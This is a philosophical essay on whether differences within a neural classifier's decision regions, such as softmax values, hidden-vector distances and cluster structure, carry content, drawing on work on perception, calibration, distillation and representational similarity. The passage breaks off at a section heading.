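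Dretske (1981), in *Sensation and Perception*, argues that a system can't classify anything without ignoring differences. His example is a device that tells novice drivers when to change gear by turning the speedometer reading into one of four tones, for speeds of 0–14, 15–24, 25–49 and 50–99 miles per hour. If all 100 speeds are equally likely, the speedometer carries log2(100), or about 6.64 bits of information. The third tone carries only 2 bits, because it narrows 100 possibilities to 25. The device classifies speeds by discarding differences such as the one between 32 and 43 miles per hour, which both produce the third tone.

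Dretske calls this the contrast between "analog" and "digital" form. A signal carries a piece of information in digital form if it carries nothing more specific about the same thing, and in analog form if it does. The sentence "the cup has coffee in it" carries that fact in digital form. A photograph of the cup carries it in analog form, because it also shows roughly how much coffee there is. When a classifier correctly labels an input "cat", the label carries that information in digital form and the softmax values carry it in analog form.

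This supports only part of the noise reading. The label does ignore the difference between A and B, but the tone also ignores the difference between 32 and 43 miles per hour, which are real speeds that a device with more tones could distinguish. Noise is variation that carries no information about the photograph, such as a rounding error in the last decimal place. Whether the gap between A and B is noise depends on how such gaps relate to what the photographs show.

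### Regions as a notation

Handwriting doesn't matter in a text because letters form a notation. In *Languages of Art* (1968), Nelson Goodman set two conditions on the characters of a notation. The characters must not overlap, so no mark can be both an "a" and a "d". It must also be possible to tell which character a mark belongs to. According to Katz (2015), in *Analog representations and their users*, this second condition requires that, for any two characters and any mark, it be theoretically possible to determine that the mark does not belong to one of them.

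Decision regions don't overlap if a convention settles ties. The second condition, that a measurement can always rule out at least one of any two regions, is harder to meet in a continuous space. Suppose the cat and dog logits are equal and ties count as "cat". A measurement with any margin of error leaves open that the dog logit is slightly higher, so it can't rule out either region.

Katz argues that Goodman's condition is much easier to meet than Goodman thought. Goodman's example is a set of straight marks that count as different characters if their lengths differ at all. Any given ruler will fail to separate some pairs of lengths, but the condition requires only that, for each pair, some possible ruler could separate them. A fine enough ruler always could, because two different lengths are always some distance apart. This argument doesn't extend to decision regions, because neighbouring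 regions touch, and only a perfectly precise measurement could place a vector that lies on their border.

A gap between the regions, like the one Azhar allows, would solve the problem. Suppose the readout gives a label only when the highest logit exceeds the next by at least 0.5. Measuring the difference between the cat and dog logits to within 0.4 would then always rule out one of the two labels. But B, whose top two logits differ by only 0.2, would no longer get a label. The vectors in the gap also must not count as a character, because a "no answer" character would have its own borders.

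A real computer doesn't need the gap, because it stores each logit with a finite number of digits and can compare two stored numbers exactly. A person who reads the logits from a screen that shows only whole numbers can't separate B from C, since both appear as (2, 2, 0). Katz would replace "theoretically possible" with "possible in practice". What is possible in practice depends on who or what uses the representations and with what technology, so he concludes that only a set of representations together with its user can be analog or not. On this view, the output vectors work like three letters for the highest-score readout, but more like the pointer on an unmarked pressure gauge for someone who reads the sizes of the softmax values.

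The two uses differ most near a border. Shea, in *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*, describes families of representations in which similar vehicles carry similar contents, as when similar firing rates of nerve cells represent similar numbers of items. If softmax values work this way, B and C have similar contents, and a small error in the vector causes only a small error in what it represents. Under the highest-score readout, B and C differ in content as much as any other pair of vectors classified as cat and dog.

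### Confidence or content?

If the sizes of the softmax values matter, they could be degrees of confidence or part of the content. Gross, in *Probabilistic Representations in Perception*, distinguishes being 70 per cent confident that it is cold from believing that there is a 70 per cent probability that it is cold. The second state requires a concept of probability, which young children may lack even though they can be more or less sure of things. On the confidence view, the output unit for "cat" can be the same vehicle in A and B, and its activation level sets the degree of confidence.

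The difference between B and D shows that confidence in "cat" alone isn't enough. *Perceptual Confidence* (Morrison, 2016) provides a better model. As a distant figure walks towards you, it first looks as though it could be your friend Isaac, then as though it probably is, and finally you see that it is. Morrison holds that the visual experience itself assigns these degrees of confidence, and that it can spread them over several possibilities, such as Isaac, a similar-looking friend, Aaron, and neither. In the classifier, B and D both spread confidence over "cat", "dog" and "car", but in different proportions.

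Suppose B has the content "there is a 51 per cent chance that this photograph shows a cat". The photograph either shows a cat or doesn't, so the chance is 100 or 0 per cent and B is always wrong. Morrison makes this objection about the distance of a ball and suggests other contents, such as "I should have fifty percent confidence" that the ball is eight metres away. For a classifier, a content about frequencies would also avoid the problem, such as "among photographs that produce outputs like B, 51 per cent show a cat". Philosophers disagree about where confidence belongs in human perception. According to Morrison, Jona Vance argues that it belongs to the attitude, while Shea generally prefers to put it in the content.

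Graded outputs also complicate the idea of a correct answer. The label "cat" is correct if the photograph shows a cat, but (0.51, 0.42, 0.07) is not simply right or wrong. It may also be unclear which of two outputs is more accurate. For a photograph of a cat, (0.5, 0.5, 0) gives the true class a higher value than (0.48, 0.26, 0.26) does. But the sum of squared errors is 0.50 for the first and about 0.41 for the second, so the second is more accurate by that measure. Morrison finds no objective way to choose between such measures for perceptual experiences. A theory that identifies content with the conditions for complete accuracy therefore doesn't fit graded outputs well.

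Denison (2017) objects in *Precision, Not Confidence, Describes the Uncertainty of Perceptual Experience* that confidence requires a question and a set of possible answers, whereas perception comes before both. Someone looking at a tablecloth by candlelight may be very confident that it is red rather than blue but unsure whether it is scarlet or crimson, though the experience is the same in both cases. Denison would describe the experience by its precision, meaning how finely it distinguishes colours, and assign confidence to a later stage.

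B's value for "cat" is only 0.51, but its values for "cat" and "dog" add up to 0.93, so B is uncertain which of the two animals the photograph shows but fairly certain that it shows one of them. A's value for "cat" is 0.94, and its values for "cat" and "dog" add up to 0.98. A is therefore much more confident than B that the photograph shows a cat, but only slightly more confident that it shows a cat or a dog.

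In *Perceptual Confidence and Categorization*, Morrison replies that most of his dispute with Denison is about terminology, but accepts that they really disagree about whether perception sorts things into categories automatically. A classifier's output layer does this because its designers gave it one unit per class, so Denison's objection has little force there. It has more force in a hidden layer, where a vector has no degree of confidence in "cat" until later weights turn it into a score for that class.

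### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70 per cent of the photographs for which it gives "cat" a value of 0.7 should show cats. Suppose three networks each label 2,000 photographs "cat", half with a softmax value of 0.94 and half with 0.51.

| Network | Cats among the 1,000 at 0.94 | Cats among the 1,000 at 0.51 | Average calibration gap |
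|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 940 | 510 | 0 |
| 2 | 800 | 650 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 725 | 725 | 0.215 |

The calibration gap for a group of photographs is the difference between the network's output value and the actual proportion of cats. For example, network 2's gap at 0.94 is 0.94 − 0.80 = 0.14. All three networks classify 1,450 of the 2,000 photographs correctly, so their labels are equally accurate.

Network 1 is calibrated. Network 2 isn't, but the difference between its values is still informative, because a photograph at 0.94 is more likely to show a cat than one at 0.51. In network 3, the difference carries no information about whether the photograph shows a cat. One can't tell from the label alone which kind of network one has.

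Good calibration doesn't guarantee informative differences either. If 72.5 per cent of all photographs show cats, a network that gives "cat" a value of 0.725 every time is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling photographs apart. Calibration also depends on which photographs are used. A network calibrated for daytime pictures may be badly overconfident at night, so the content "51 per cent of photographs with outputs like this show a cat" has no definite truth value until someone specifies which photographs count.

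Training encourages calibration up to a point. With cross-entropy, the usual training objective, the penalty for each photograph is −ln(p), where p is the softmax value of the correct class. For a photograph of a cat, A's penalty is 0.07 and B's is 0.67, although both have the right label. Suppose a two-class network gives the same output for every photograph in a group, and 70 per cent of them show cats. Its average penalty is lowest, at 0.61, if it gives "cat" a value of 0.7, and rises to 0.89 if it gives 0.94. But once a network labels every training example correctly, further training can keep lowering the penalty by pushing the values of the correct classes towards 1. The network may then become overconfident about new photographs, on which it still makes mistakes.

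### What a student network can learn from the differences

The values of the losing classes can also hold information. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, point out that a network may give one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7, and swap those probabilities for another 2. The network labels both images "2", but the small values indicate which other digit each one resembles.

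To pass this information on, they trained a small network, the student, to match the outputs of a larger one, the teacher, a method called distillation. Because the informative values are so small, they divided the logits by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. At T = 4, A's values change from (0.94, 0.05, 0.02) to (0.54, 0.26, 0.20). The label stays the same, but the larger values for the other two classes give the student more to learn from.

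On 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, the teacher made 67 recognition errors and a smaller network trained in the ordinary way made 146. A network of that smaller size made 74 when it also learned to match the teacher's outputs at a temperature of 20.

Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the images used to train a student. The student made 206 test errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes. Most of the errors occurred because the constant added to its score for "3" was much too low. When they raised this constant by 3.5, the value that gave the best test results, the student made 109 errors and got 98.6 per cent of the threes right. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's graded outputs for images of other digits. In a harder version, the student saw only 7s and 8s. After a similar correction, its error rate on all ten digits was 13.2 per cent, far below the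 90 per cent expected from guessing.

*Subclass Distillation* (2020) applied the idea to differences within a class. The researchers merged the digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and had the teacher divide these into ten subclasses of its own. A student trained only on the two labels had an error rate of 1.57 per cent. Ordinary distillation reduced this to 1.23 per cent, and matching the teacher's subclasses reduced it to 0.93 per cent. The distinctions within each class were therefore useful even though the task had only two answers.

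These results are strong evidence against treating all within-region differences as noise. They don't show whether these differences express confidence or content, because a high second value can mean either. Denison describes a similar ambiguity in a blurred black dot on white paper, which may look like a sharp dot in an uncertain position or like a smudge. B could likewise mean "probably a cat, possibly a dog" or "a cat that looks rather like a dog".

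### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) introduced an experiment in which a student learns to classify digits from outputs that aren't class scores, an effect they call subliminal learning. In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, Chauhan and Shah (2026) used networks with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the teacher's initial random weights and learned to match only the teacher's three extra outputs on images of pure noise.

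The student's digit outputs received no training, yet they classified 54.3 per cent of real digits correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment 100 times with somewhat smaller networks. Accuracy averaged 55.28 per cent and ranged from 26 to 76 per cent across runs. The label depends only on the ten digit scores, so differences in the extra outputs are differences within a region.

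The effect depends on shared initial weights. In one series of runs, the student's accuracy was 64.3 per cent with shared weights but 9.3 per cent when Chauhan and Shah reset the output layer to new random weights. The teacher also had to stay fairly close to its initial weights. When they trained it with much larger steps, it still classified 94.8 per cent of digits correctly, but the student's accuracy fell to 10.4 per cent.

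On real digits, the extra outputs carried about 1.84 bits of information about the digit class when the student learned successfully and 1.79 bits when it learned nothing. These estimates are rough, but how close they are suggests that a signal can contain information that a particular student can't use.

Kitkana and Arora traced the learning to a slight overlap between two directions of change in the student's weights. One direction improves the match with the teacher's extra outputs, and the other improves digit classification. The cosine between them averaged only 0.0075 but was positive at 78 per cent of training steps. When they removed the overlapping part from each step, digit accuracy fell to 10.14 per cent, although the student still learned to match the extra outputs about as well as before.

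Subliminal learning is weak evidence that the extra outputs have contents like "this is a 3", because the student trains on noise images that contain no digits. The outputs carry information about the teacher's weights, which only a student whose starting weights nearly match the teacher's can use. Hinton and colleagues' student, by contrast, learned from differences that reflected how real images resemble one another.

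### When does information become content?

Gross discusses Ned Block's objection that being sensitive to something isn't the same as representing it. The roots of pea plants respond to how variable the supply of nutrients is, but few people would say that the plants represent this variability. Similarly, a network's softmax values could vary with the difficulty of a photograph without representing that difficulty.

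Gross replies with a sufficient condition for representation that Shea proposed in 2018. Roughly, an internal state represents something in the world if it carries information about that thing and doing so helps explain how the system came to perform its task, or how it performs it reliably. Gross applies this to a 2015 experiment by van Bergen and colleagues, in which people judged the tilt of striped patches while a scanner recorded activity in their visual cortex. From this activity, the researchers estimated how precisely the brain had encoded the tilt on each trial. When the encoding was more precise, people's judgements varied less, even when the tilt was the same. Gross takes this as some evidence, though far from conclusive, that the brain uses information about its own uncertainty.

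A difference in confidence between A and B, like a difference in content, requires the system to use what distinguishes them. Gross holds that a state's functional role determines which attitude it involves. If nothing after the highest-score readout responds to the difference between A and B, they have the same role in that system and so don't differ in confidence.

Dretske's examples suggest that differences inside a region don't carry content just because an engineer could attach a more sensitive readout. A warning light for oil pressure has two meaningful states, on and off. A manufacturer could make its brightness show the pressure, but in an ordinary car a slightly dimmer light doesn't mean slightly lower pressure. Similarly, a child with keen eyesight may receive more information from a daffodil than her short-sighted teacher does, yet not know that it is a daffodil until she learns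 to extract that information. Mallory draws the same distinction for neural networks, between the ways a medium can vary and the variations that the network's operations are sensitive to.

Possible uses are also too easy to find to show that a difference carries content. Someone could build a device that opens a door whenever the last stored digit of the cat logit is odd. If that possibility were enough to give the digit content, the digit would already carry an instruction about doors in every classifier.

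But requiring constant use would be too strict, since a map in a drawer still has content. Unlike the cat logit's last digit, the map has an established way of being read. Lee, Myers and Rabin (2022) similarly define analog systems by the use of interpretation rules that map the structure of the representations. If engineers record a classifier's softmax values and customarily read such values as probabilities, the records can have content before anyone opens the file.

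Cross-entropy training, however, penalised B ten times as much as A for the same correct label. The class scores are therefore more plausible candidates for carrying content than the three extra outputs, which the teacher's training never rewarded. By Shea's condition, this history could matter if tracking probabilities helped the network learn its task. But a finished camera that keeps only the label may still not represent probabilities, because training can reward a distinction that the finished system never uses.

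When something does use the difference, how it is used helps to decide between confidence and content. A wildlife camera that sends every photograph with a top value below 0.6 to a human reviewer uses that value as a measure of confidence in the label. It separates A from B but treats B and D alike. If it instead sends possible dogs to one reviewer and possible cars to another, the runner-up becomes part of the information the output gives the rest of the system, and B and D are different answers. The best case for content about frequencies is a monitor that compares the softmax values with the actual proportions of cats and corrects the values when they don't match, because it treats the values themselves as something that can be wrong.

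## Can two different networks give the same answer, or only similar ones?

The distance between two vectors from the same layer of one network is well defined. Suppose a second network, trained on the same photographs, also answers "cat". The two networks have different weights, so the same photograph produces different hidden vectors. If one hidden layer has two units and the other has three, the distance between the vectors (8, 1) and (0.2, 5, 3) is undefined, because they are points in different spaces. Even if the layers had the same number of units, the distance wouldn't be very meaningful, because units in separately trained networks rarely correspond to each other.

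The labels are easier to compare than the hidden vectors, because people decided what each output unit stands for but not what the hidden vectors stand for. Two networks that both output "cat" therefore give the same answer to the question "cat, dog or car?" Philosophers have argued since the early 1990s about whether the hidden states of two networks, or the thoughts of two people, can have the same content or only similar contents.

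### Content from relative position

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed in 1989 that the closer two points are in a network's state space, the more similar their meanings, a view known as state-space semantics. In early versions, each axis stood for a property, such as the amount of light in one range of wavelengths. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected in 1992 that two people's spaces are then the same only if their axes have the same meanings. Churchland's account therefore assumes that we already know what it is for two people to mean the same thing, which is what he set out to explain.

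Churchland revised the view in 1998. In a passage that Shea quotes, he writes that a point gets its content from its position relative to all the other contentful points and from its causal relations to stable features of the environment, so the meanings of the axes no longer matter. Townsend describes how Churchland would compare two networks. For each network, Churchland would average the vectors of each category to get its prototype, then join the prototypes with lines to form a solid. The networks represent the categories alike if their solids have the same shape, regardless of their position or orientation in state space.

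### Correlating the distances

Laakso and Cottrell (1998) quantified this comparison in *How Can I Know What You Think?* They ran the same m inputs through both networks and recorded the hidden vectors. Within each network, they measured the distance between every pair of vectors, which gives m(m − 1)/2 distances. They then calculated the correlation between the two lists. It is 1 if the distances rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if large distances in one network go with small ones in the other. Moving, rotating, reflecting or uniformly stretching either set of vectors does not change the correlation.

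Here are three invented networks, each with one photograph of a cat, a dog and a car.

| Network | Cat | Dog | Car | Cat–dog | Cat–car | Dog–car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 4) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 7, 1) | (1, 1, 9) | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | (3, 4) | (0, 4) | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Networks 1 and 2 have different numbers of units, but every distance in network 2 is twice the corresponding distance in network 1, so the correlation is 1. For networks 1 and 3, the distances differ from their averages by (−1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1), so the correlation is −2/√(2 × 2) = −1.

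Churchland also suggested a measure that divides the difference between each pair of corresponding distances by their sum, averages the results and subtracts the average from 1. It gives 0.67 for networks 1 and 2 but 0.83 for networks 1 and 3, so it ranks the two pairs in the opposite order from the correlation. Townsend also found that the two measures can conflict, and prefers the correlation because it is more sensitive to how the points are arranged.

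Neither measure shows whether the networks give the same labels. All three networks could label their photographs correctly, because an output layer can separate any three points that don't lie on one line. Conversely, swapping the output weights for "cat" and "dog" in network 2 would swap its labels for the two animals but leave its correlation with network 1 at 1.

Three distances can easily match by chance. Laakso and Cottrell used 627 colour samples, which give 196,251 distances per network. The networks had to classify each sample as red, yellow, green, blue or purple from measurements of light at different wavelengths. Laakso and Cottrell encoded the measurements in three ways, as if for species with different sense organs. A fourth encoding ignored the light and numbered the samples from 001 to 627, with one input unit per digit. These numbers still carried some information about colour,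 because the list of samples was ordered by colour.

In the first experiment, five networks with three hidden units each and different starting weights learned from each encoding. Correlations between networks with the same encoding were all above 0.87. They were above 0.8 across the three encodings of light and somewhat lower with the numbered samples. The second experiment varied the number of hidden units. Networks with one or two units failed to learn the task, but those with three to ten had an average correlation of 0.93 with one another when they used the same encoding. Their correlation with their own inputs was only 0.23 for light and 0.33 for numbers, so the hidden layers had rearranged the samples rather than copied them.

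Laakso and Cottrell conclude that different individuals, even with different sense organs, may represent the world in similar ways. But in their second experiment, the correlation between networks trained on light and networks trained on numbers was only about 0.3. They attribute this mainly to shorter training. These networks were all learning the same five labels, so learning the same labels doesn't guarantee the same arrangement.

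### Why similar may not be good enough

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, reply that a measure of similar content would be of little use even if it worked. They consider four things a theory of meaning should do, and argue that each requires identical contents.

The first is to give truth conditions. An ordinary theory assigns the property of being dead to the word "dead", so "Nixon is dead" is true exactly when Nixon is dead. A theory based on similarity could only assign a range of properties similar to being dead. Being comatose on one's deathbed is quite similar to being dead, so the theory would count the sentence as true even if Nixon were comatose but still alive. Settling for rough truth doesn't solve the problem. If a sentence were roughly true whenever its subject was similar to what the sentence describes, "dogs are cats" would be roughly true, because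 dogs are similar to cats, but it isn't.

A theory of meaning should also explain composition, how the meanings of words determine the meanings of phrases. "Brown" has to contribute the same thing to "brown dog" and "brown cat", or nobody could work out a new phrase from familiar words. Fodor and Lepore's own example is less convincing. Cats are similar to leopards because both are felines, and leopards to explosions because both are dangerous, but cats aren't similar to explosions. This shows that similarity isn't transitive, but not that composition fails, because a sentence about a leopard isn't part of a sentence about an explosion.

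Translation depends on composition, because a language has infinitely many sentences and a translator with a finite dictionary has to build them up from words. So translation has the same problem, even though it looks like the best case for similarity because translators often settle for an approximate match.

The fourth job is explaining action. If someone wants something and believes that she can get it only by doing Q, she will normally try to do Q. This explanation works only if her belief is about the same thing she wants. Manufacturers make zircons to resemble diamonds, but a person who wants a diamond has no reason to visit a shop that sells only zircons. Fodor and Lepore add that a landscape with a tiger in it can look much like one without, and that noticing the difference is a large part of what minds are for. Unlike identical things, similar things are alike only in some respects,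 and it can matter which.

The arguments from composition and translation matter little for a three-class network, because it never combines its labels into sentences. The other two arguments do apply. If a hidden state means "cat" in one network and "cat or lynx" in another, the first state is false of a lynx and the second is true of it, however similar the two states are. A wildlife camera that keeps photos of cats and deletes photos of dogs treats B, at (2, 1.8, 0), and C, at (1.8, 2, 0), in opposite ways, although the two vectors are close.

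### Is there a usable notion of similar content?

Fodor and Lepore also deny that anyone has a usable notion of similar content. Nearness depends on the choice of axes. In a space of faces, if you replaced nose width with the owner's weight, nearness would no longer predict which faces look alike. People's axes may also differ. If you place Nebraska a thousand miles from Guadalajara and I have never heard of Guadalajara, your concept of Nebraska has a position on an axis that mine lacks. No rule determines how much less similar this makes our concepts.

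Fodor and Lepore accuse Churchland of confusing semantic spaces, whose axes are properties, with neural spaces, whose axes are neurons. Laakso and Cottrell compared neural spaces, and a match between neural spaces doesn't show a match in meaning. Even a partial match in meaning may not make two concepts similar. Two people might agree on how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, while one of them also has an axis for being alive and thinks rocks are more alive than turtles. Their concepts of a rock agree on the three axes they share, but it would be odd to call those concepts similar.

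In the 2003 thesis, Shea replies that this objection assumes each unit adds an axis of meaning. If clusters of vectors carry content instead, a layer can have more units without having more contents. Shea agrees that nothing could have similar contents if identical contents were impossible, but points out that the correlation method allows for identity as its limiting case. Two networks with the same design and starting weights, trained on the same examples in the same order, would have a correlation of 1. This answers the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't show that distances between hidden vectors measure content, an assumption Laakso and Cottrell mostly take from Churchland.

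### A path of small steps

Sameness is transitive, which means that if x is the same as y, and y is the same as z, then x is the same as z. Similarity is not transitive. For example, the straight line from logit vector A, at (4, 1, 0), to logit vector C, at (1.8, 2, 0), can be divided into ten equal steps. Each step lowers the cat logit by 0.22, raises the dog logit by 0.1 and covers a distance of about 0.24.

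| Step | Logits (cat, dog, car) | Distance from A | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (A) | (4, 1, 0) | 0 | cat |
| 5 | (2.9, 1.5, 0) | 1.21 | cat |
| 9 | (2.02, 1.9, 0) | 2.17 | cat |
| 10 (C) | (1.8, 2, 0) | 2.42 | dog |

We can't define "the same answer" as being less than 0.25 apart. Each vector on the path is that close to the next, so by transitivity A and C would be the same answer. But they are 2.42 apart, so the cutoff makes them different answers. A smaller cutoff fails in the same way on a path with more steps. Sharing a label is transitive, but it counts the vectors at steps 9 and 10 as different answers even though they are no farther apart than other neighbors on the path. A theory of similar content is consistent with all of this, but it can't use similarity alone to sort vectors into types.

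Two networks that each resemble a third may not resemble each other. If networks X and Y have a correlation of r, and so do Y and Z, the correlation between X and Z can be as low as 2r² − 1. For r = 0.9 that is 0.62. For r = 0.7 it is slightly below zero, so X and Z might be uncorrelated.

### Matching one cluster at a time

Shea proposes comparing individual clusters rather than whole arrangements, so one pair of clusters can match even if no others do. A cluster in one network matches a cluster in another if the same inputs activate both, regardless of the number of units or where the clusters lie. If networks 1 and 3 each had one cluster for cat photographs, one for dogs and one for cars, all three pairs would match despite the correlation of −1.

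In Shea's view, distances between vectors help determine which ones form a cluster, but the distance between two clusters is not part of what either represents. So if two networks have clusters, use the same samples and give the same outputs, a high correlation between their distances is strong evidence that their contents match, but a low correlation isn't evidence that their contents differ. The philosopher Francisco Calvo Garzón objected to Laakso and Cottrell's test because networks might arrange the same contents differently. Shea accepts this as a limit of the test, but thinks the arrangement of points still matters because one needs the distances to find the clusters.

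In practice, two networks rarely group exactly the same photographs. If 95 of the 100 photographs in one cluster also fall in the matching cluster of the other network, someone has to decide whether 95 is enough, and small differences can add up over a chain of such matches, as they did from A to C. Shea can answer that a cluster's content is the property its photographs share, not the list of photographs. Both clusters may then have exactly the same content, "this is a cat", even if some cats fall in only one of them. But this requires a way to tell which property a cluster represents, since two networks can group the same photographs by detecting different properties.

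### Resembling the domain

Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie explain the match between networks by what both networks represent. According to Townsend, they hold in *Notes towards a structuralist theory of mental representation* (2004) that a set of hidden vectors represents a domain because the relations between the vectors mirror relations between things in that domain. They call this second-order resemblance. On a weather map, for example, closely spaced lines of equal pressure represent a steep change in pressure, although the spacing of ink on paper is nothing like air pressure. A photograph of a red apple, by contrast, has a first-order resemblance to the apple because it shares the apple's colour.

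O'Brien and Opie define resemblance between two systems, each a set of objects with relations between them. The first system resembles the second if at least some of its objects and relations can be paired with those of the second so that, whenever a paired relation holds between objects in the first, its partner holds between their partners. They acknowledge that this is weak, since "some" may mean very few. Resemblance is stronger if every object in the first system has a partner and all the relations are preserved, and strongest if the two systems match one to one.

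Views of this kind are popular. Artiga (2026) lists ten works that defend versions of them, including a later one by Shea, and quotes Gualtiero Piccinini's 2018 remark that there is "an emerging consensus" in favour of a structural account.

If such a view is right, two networks trained on one domain should resemble each other because both resemble the domain. But resemblance alone can leave open what their states represent. If five hues are spaced equally around a circle, rotating or reflecting the circle gives ten ways to assign the hues to the points. All ten preserve every distance between hues, so the arrangement doesn't determine which point is red. Churchland's other condition, the causal link to the environment, would have to determine that.

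### Testing faces and colours

Townsend, who wrote the thesis under O'Brien and Opie's supervision, tested these ideas on far more networks than earlier philosophers had used. The first set learned to recognise people in photographs from two collections, CAFE (ten people, eight pictures each) and Yale (fifteen people, eleven pictures each). For each collection, Townsend trained 20 networks with 80 hidden units and 105 smaller ones with 5 to 25. The networks correctly identified at least 98.7 per cent of the training pictures and 91 to 99 per cent of new ones.

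Townsend calculated three correlations for every pair of networks in a group. The first used the distances between all pictures, as in Laakso and Cottrell's method. The second used only the distances between people's prototypes, and the third only the distances between pictures of the same person.

| Distances compared | CAFE, 80 units | Yale, 80 units | CAFE, 5–25 units | Yale, 5–25 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
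| All pictures | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Between people's prototypes | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Within each person's pictures | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

(Townsend's text gives 0.06 instead of 0.08 for the smaller CAFE networks.)

The smaller networks agreed on almost nothing except which pictures show the same person, yet they look very similar by Laakso and Cottrell's method. A calculation shows how this can happen. The CAFE pictures form 3,160 pairs, of which 280 show the same person twice. Suppose that in each of two networks those 280 pairs are 1 apart, and the other pairs are 10 apart on average with a standard deviation of 1.2. Even if that variation is unrelated in the two networks, the correlation across all pairs is 0.83, because both networks put the same 280 pairs close together.

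This also weakens the original colour results, since a correlation of 0.93 might reflect little more than five shared groups. Townsend's colour networks suggest that it reflects more. Each network learned to classify samples from the Munsell colour system by only one of its three properties: hue, lightness or saturation. Among networks trained on the same task and data, with 2 to 25 hidden units, the average correlation was 0.92 to 0.98 for distances between prototypes and 0.48 to 0.81 for distances within a category. Networks trained on different tasks with the same samples had correlations of only 0.07 to 0.57, so the arrangement depended on the task as well as the samples.

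Townsend then compared the prototypes with the Munsell system, placing hues evenly around a circle and lightness and saturation along straight lines. The average correlations were between 0.89 and 0.97. Training had treated every wrong hue as equally wrong, so the labels didn't indicate that red is closer to yellow than to green. This is good evidence for structural resemblance in these networks, but training doesn't account for all of it. Averaging the raw inputs by category already gave prototypes whose distances correlated at 0.76 to 0.88 with those in the hidden layer.

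The faces are weaker evidence that closer prototypes mean greater resemblance. In one of the 80-unit networks, Townsend checked which people had the closest prototypes and which had the most distant, but it was unclear whether anyone would judge their likeness the same way. The distances may have reflected accidental features of the photographs.

Townsend concludes that the colour results contradict Shea's claim that relations between clusters don't matter. The results do show a regularity that Shea's account leaves out. But Shea's claim is about what determines content, and the smaller face networks support it, because they named people accurately without sharing an arrangement. Townsend also notes that the colour networks don't explicitly use the relations they encode, and calls these relations unexploited content. If a difference carries content only when the system uses it or has an established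 way of reading it, someone could extract information from these relations, but they are not yet part of the answer.

### Larger networks and other measures

For large image classifiers, the neural collapse that Papyan and colleagues observed is evidence of limited convergence. At full collapse, each class forms a single tight cluster and the clusters are equally far apart, so any two networks with the same classes would have a correlation of 1 on their training images. But cats would be no closer to dogs than to cars. The networks would match perfectly because the arrangement had lost all information about which classes are alike, and the labels could be assigned to the clusters in any way with an equally good fit. Zhao and colleagues' experiments showed that convergence also depends on the training algorithm.

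Brains seem to keep more of this information. Neuroscientists compare brain scans using representational similarity analysis, a method closely related to Laakso and Cottrell's. Townsend describes a 2012 study in which Raizada and Connolly used scans of six people looking at eight categories of object. For each person, they hid the labels, tried all 40,320 ways of assigning them, and chose the one that best matched the average arrangement in the other five people. They got 44 of the 48 labels right, so relative position was enough to identify most of the categories across people.

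Researchers disagree about how far to trust such comparisons. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes the field as "hopelessly replete with competing methods" and says researchers still don't agree on what it means for two neural systems to be alike. Brown and Farivar argue in *The topology of representational geometry* that comparing distances pair by pair can't capture the shape of a representational space. For example, points spread around a complete ring and points around a ring with a small gap have almost the same pairwise distances, so the correlation between the two sets of distances is close to 1. But only the complete ring, like the circle of hues, can be followed all the way round in small steps. Brown and Farivar use topology, the mathematics of how shapes connect, to detect such differences.

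A high score can also mislead researchers about how a system works. Comparisons of primate visual systems with deep networks have produced contradictory findings, and Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show that this could be because researchers wrongly inferred similar mechanisms from similar arrangements of vectors. The distances show only where each input's vector lies, not which features of the input put it there or what later layers do with it. Swapping vectors within each network can test what later layers do with them, but finding out which features matter requires changing the inputs as well.

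## What does a region represent?

Even if every vector in a classifier's "cat" region is the same answer, it isn't obvious what that answer means. The natural reading is "this photograph shows a cat", but it could also mean "this photograph shows cat-like fur", or just "this is one of the photographs that end up in this region". Which outputs count as mistakes depends on the reading. If the network labels a photograph of a coat with cat-like fur "cat", it is wrong on the first reading and right on the other two.

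Williams and colleagues ask the same question about networks in general: what makes an internal state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things? Philosophers call an answer to this question a theory of content.

### The disjunction problem

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1987 that the simplest theory of representation, in which a state represents whatever causes it, can't be right. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains his argument with a state that dogs normally cause but that a horse sometimes causes in poor light. If the state represents whatever causes it, its content is "dog or horse in poor light", and applying it to the horse is not a mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem because a statement joined by "or" is a disjunction.

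Suppose a classifier's "cat" region means "this input belongs to S", where S is the set of all inputs whose output vectors land in that region. The network could be wrong only if it put an input from outside S in the region, which the definition of S rules out. It would therefore never misrepresent an input, even if its designers judged that it had mislabeled nine photographs in ten.

Measuring how much information a region carries is not enough alone to determine what it represents. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares a person with normal sight to one wearing prism glasses that flip the image. The wearer reaches left for an object on the right, and it is natural to say that their visual system misrepresents where things are. But flipping an image loses no information, so both people's visual states carry the same amount of information about the object's location.

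Correlation also does not determine which link in a causal chain a state represents. Baker and colleagues give the example of nerve cells that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Such a cell's activity correlates with an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, and a small piece of texture. Similarly, the "cat" region correlates with cats, the light they reflect, and certain patterns of pixels.

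### The designers' labels

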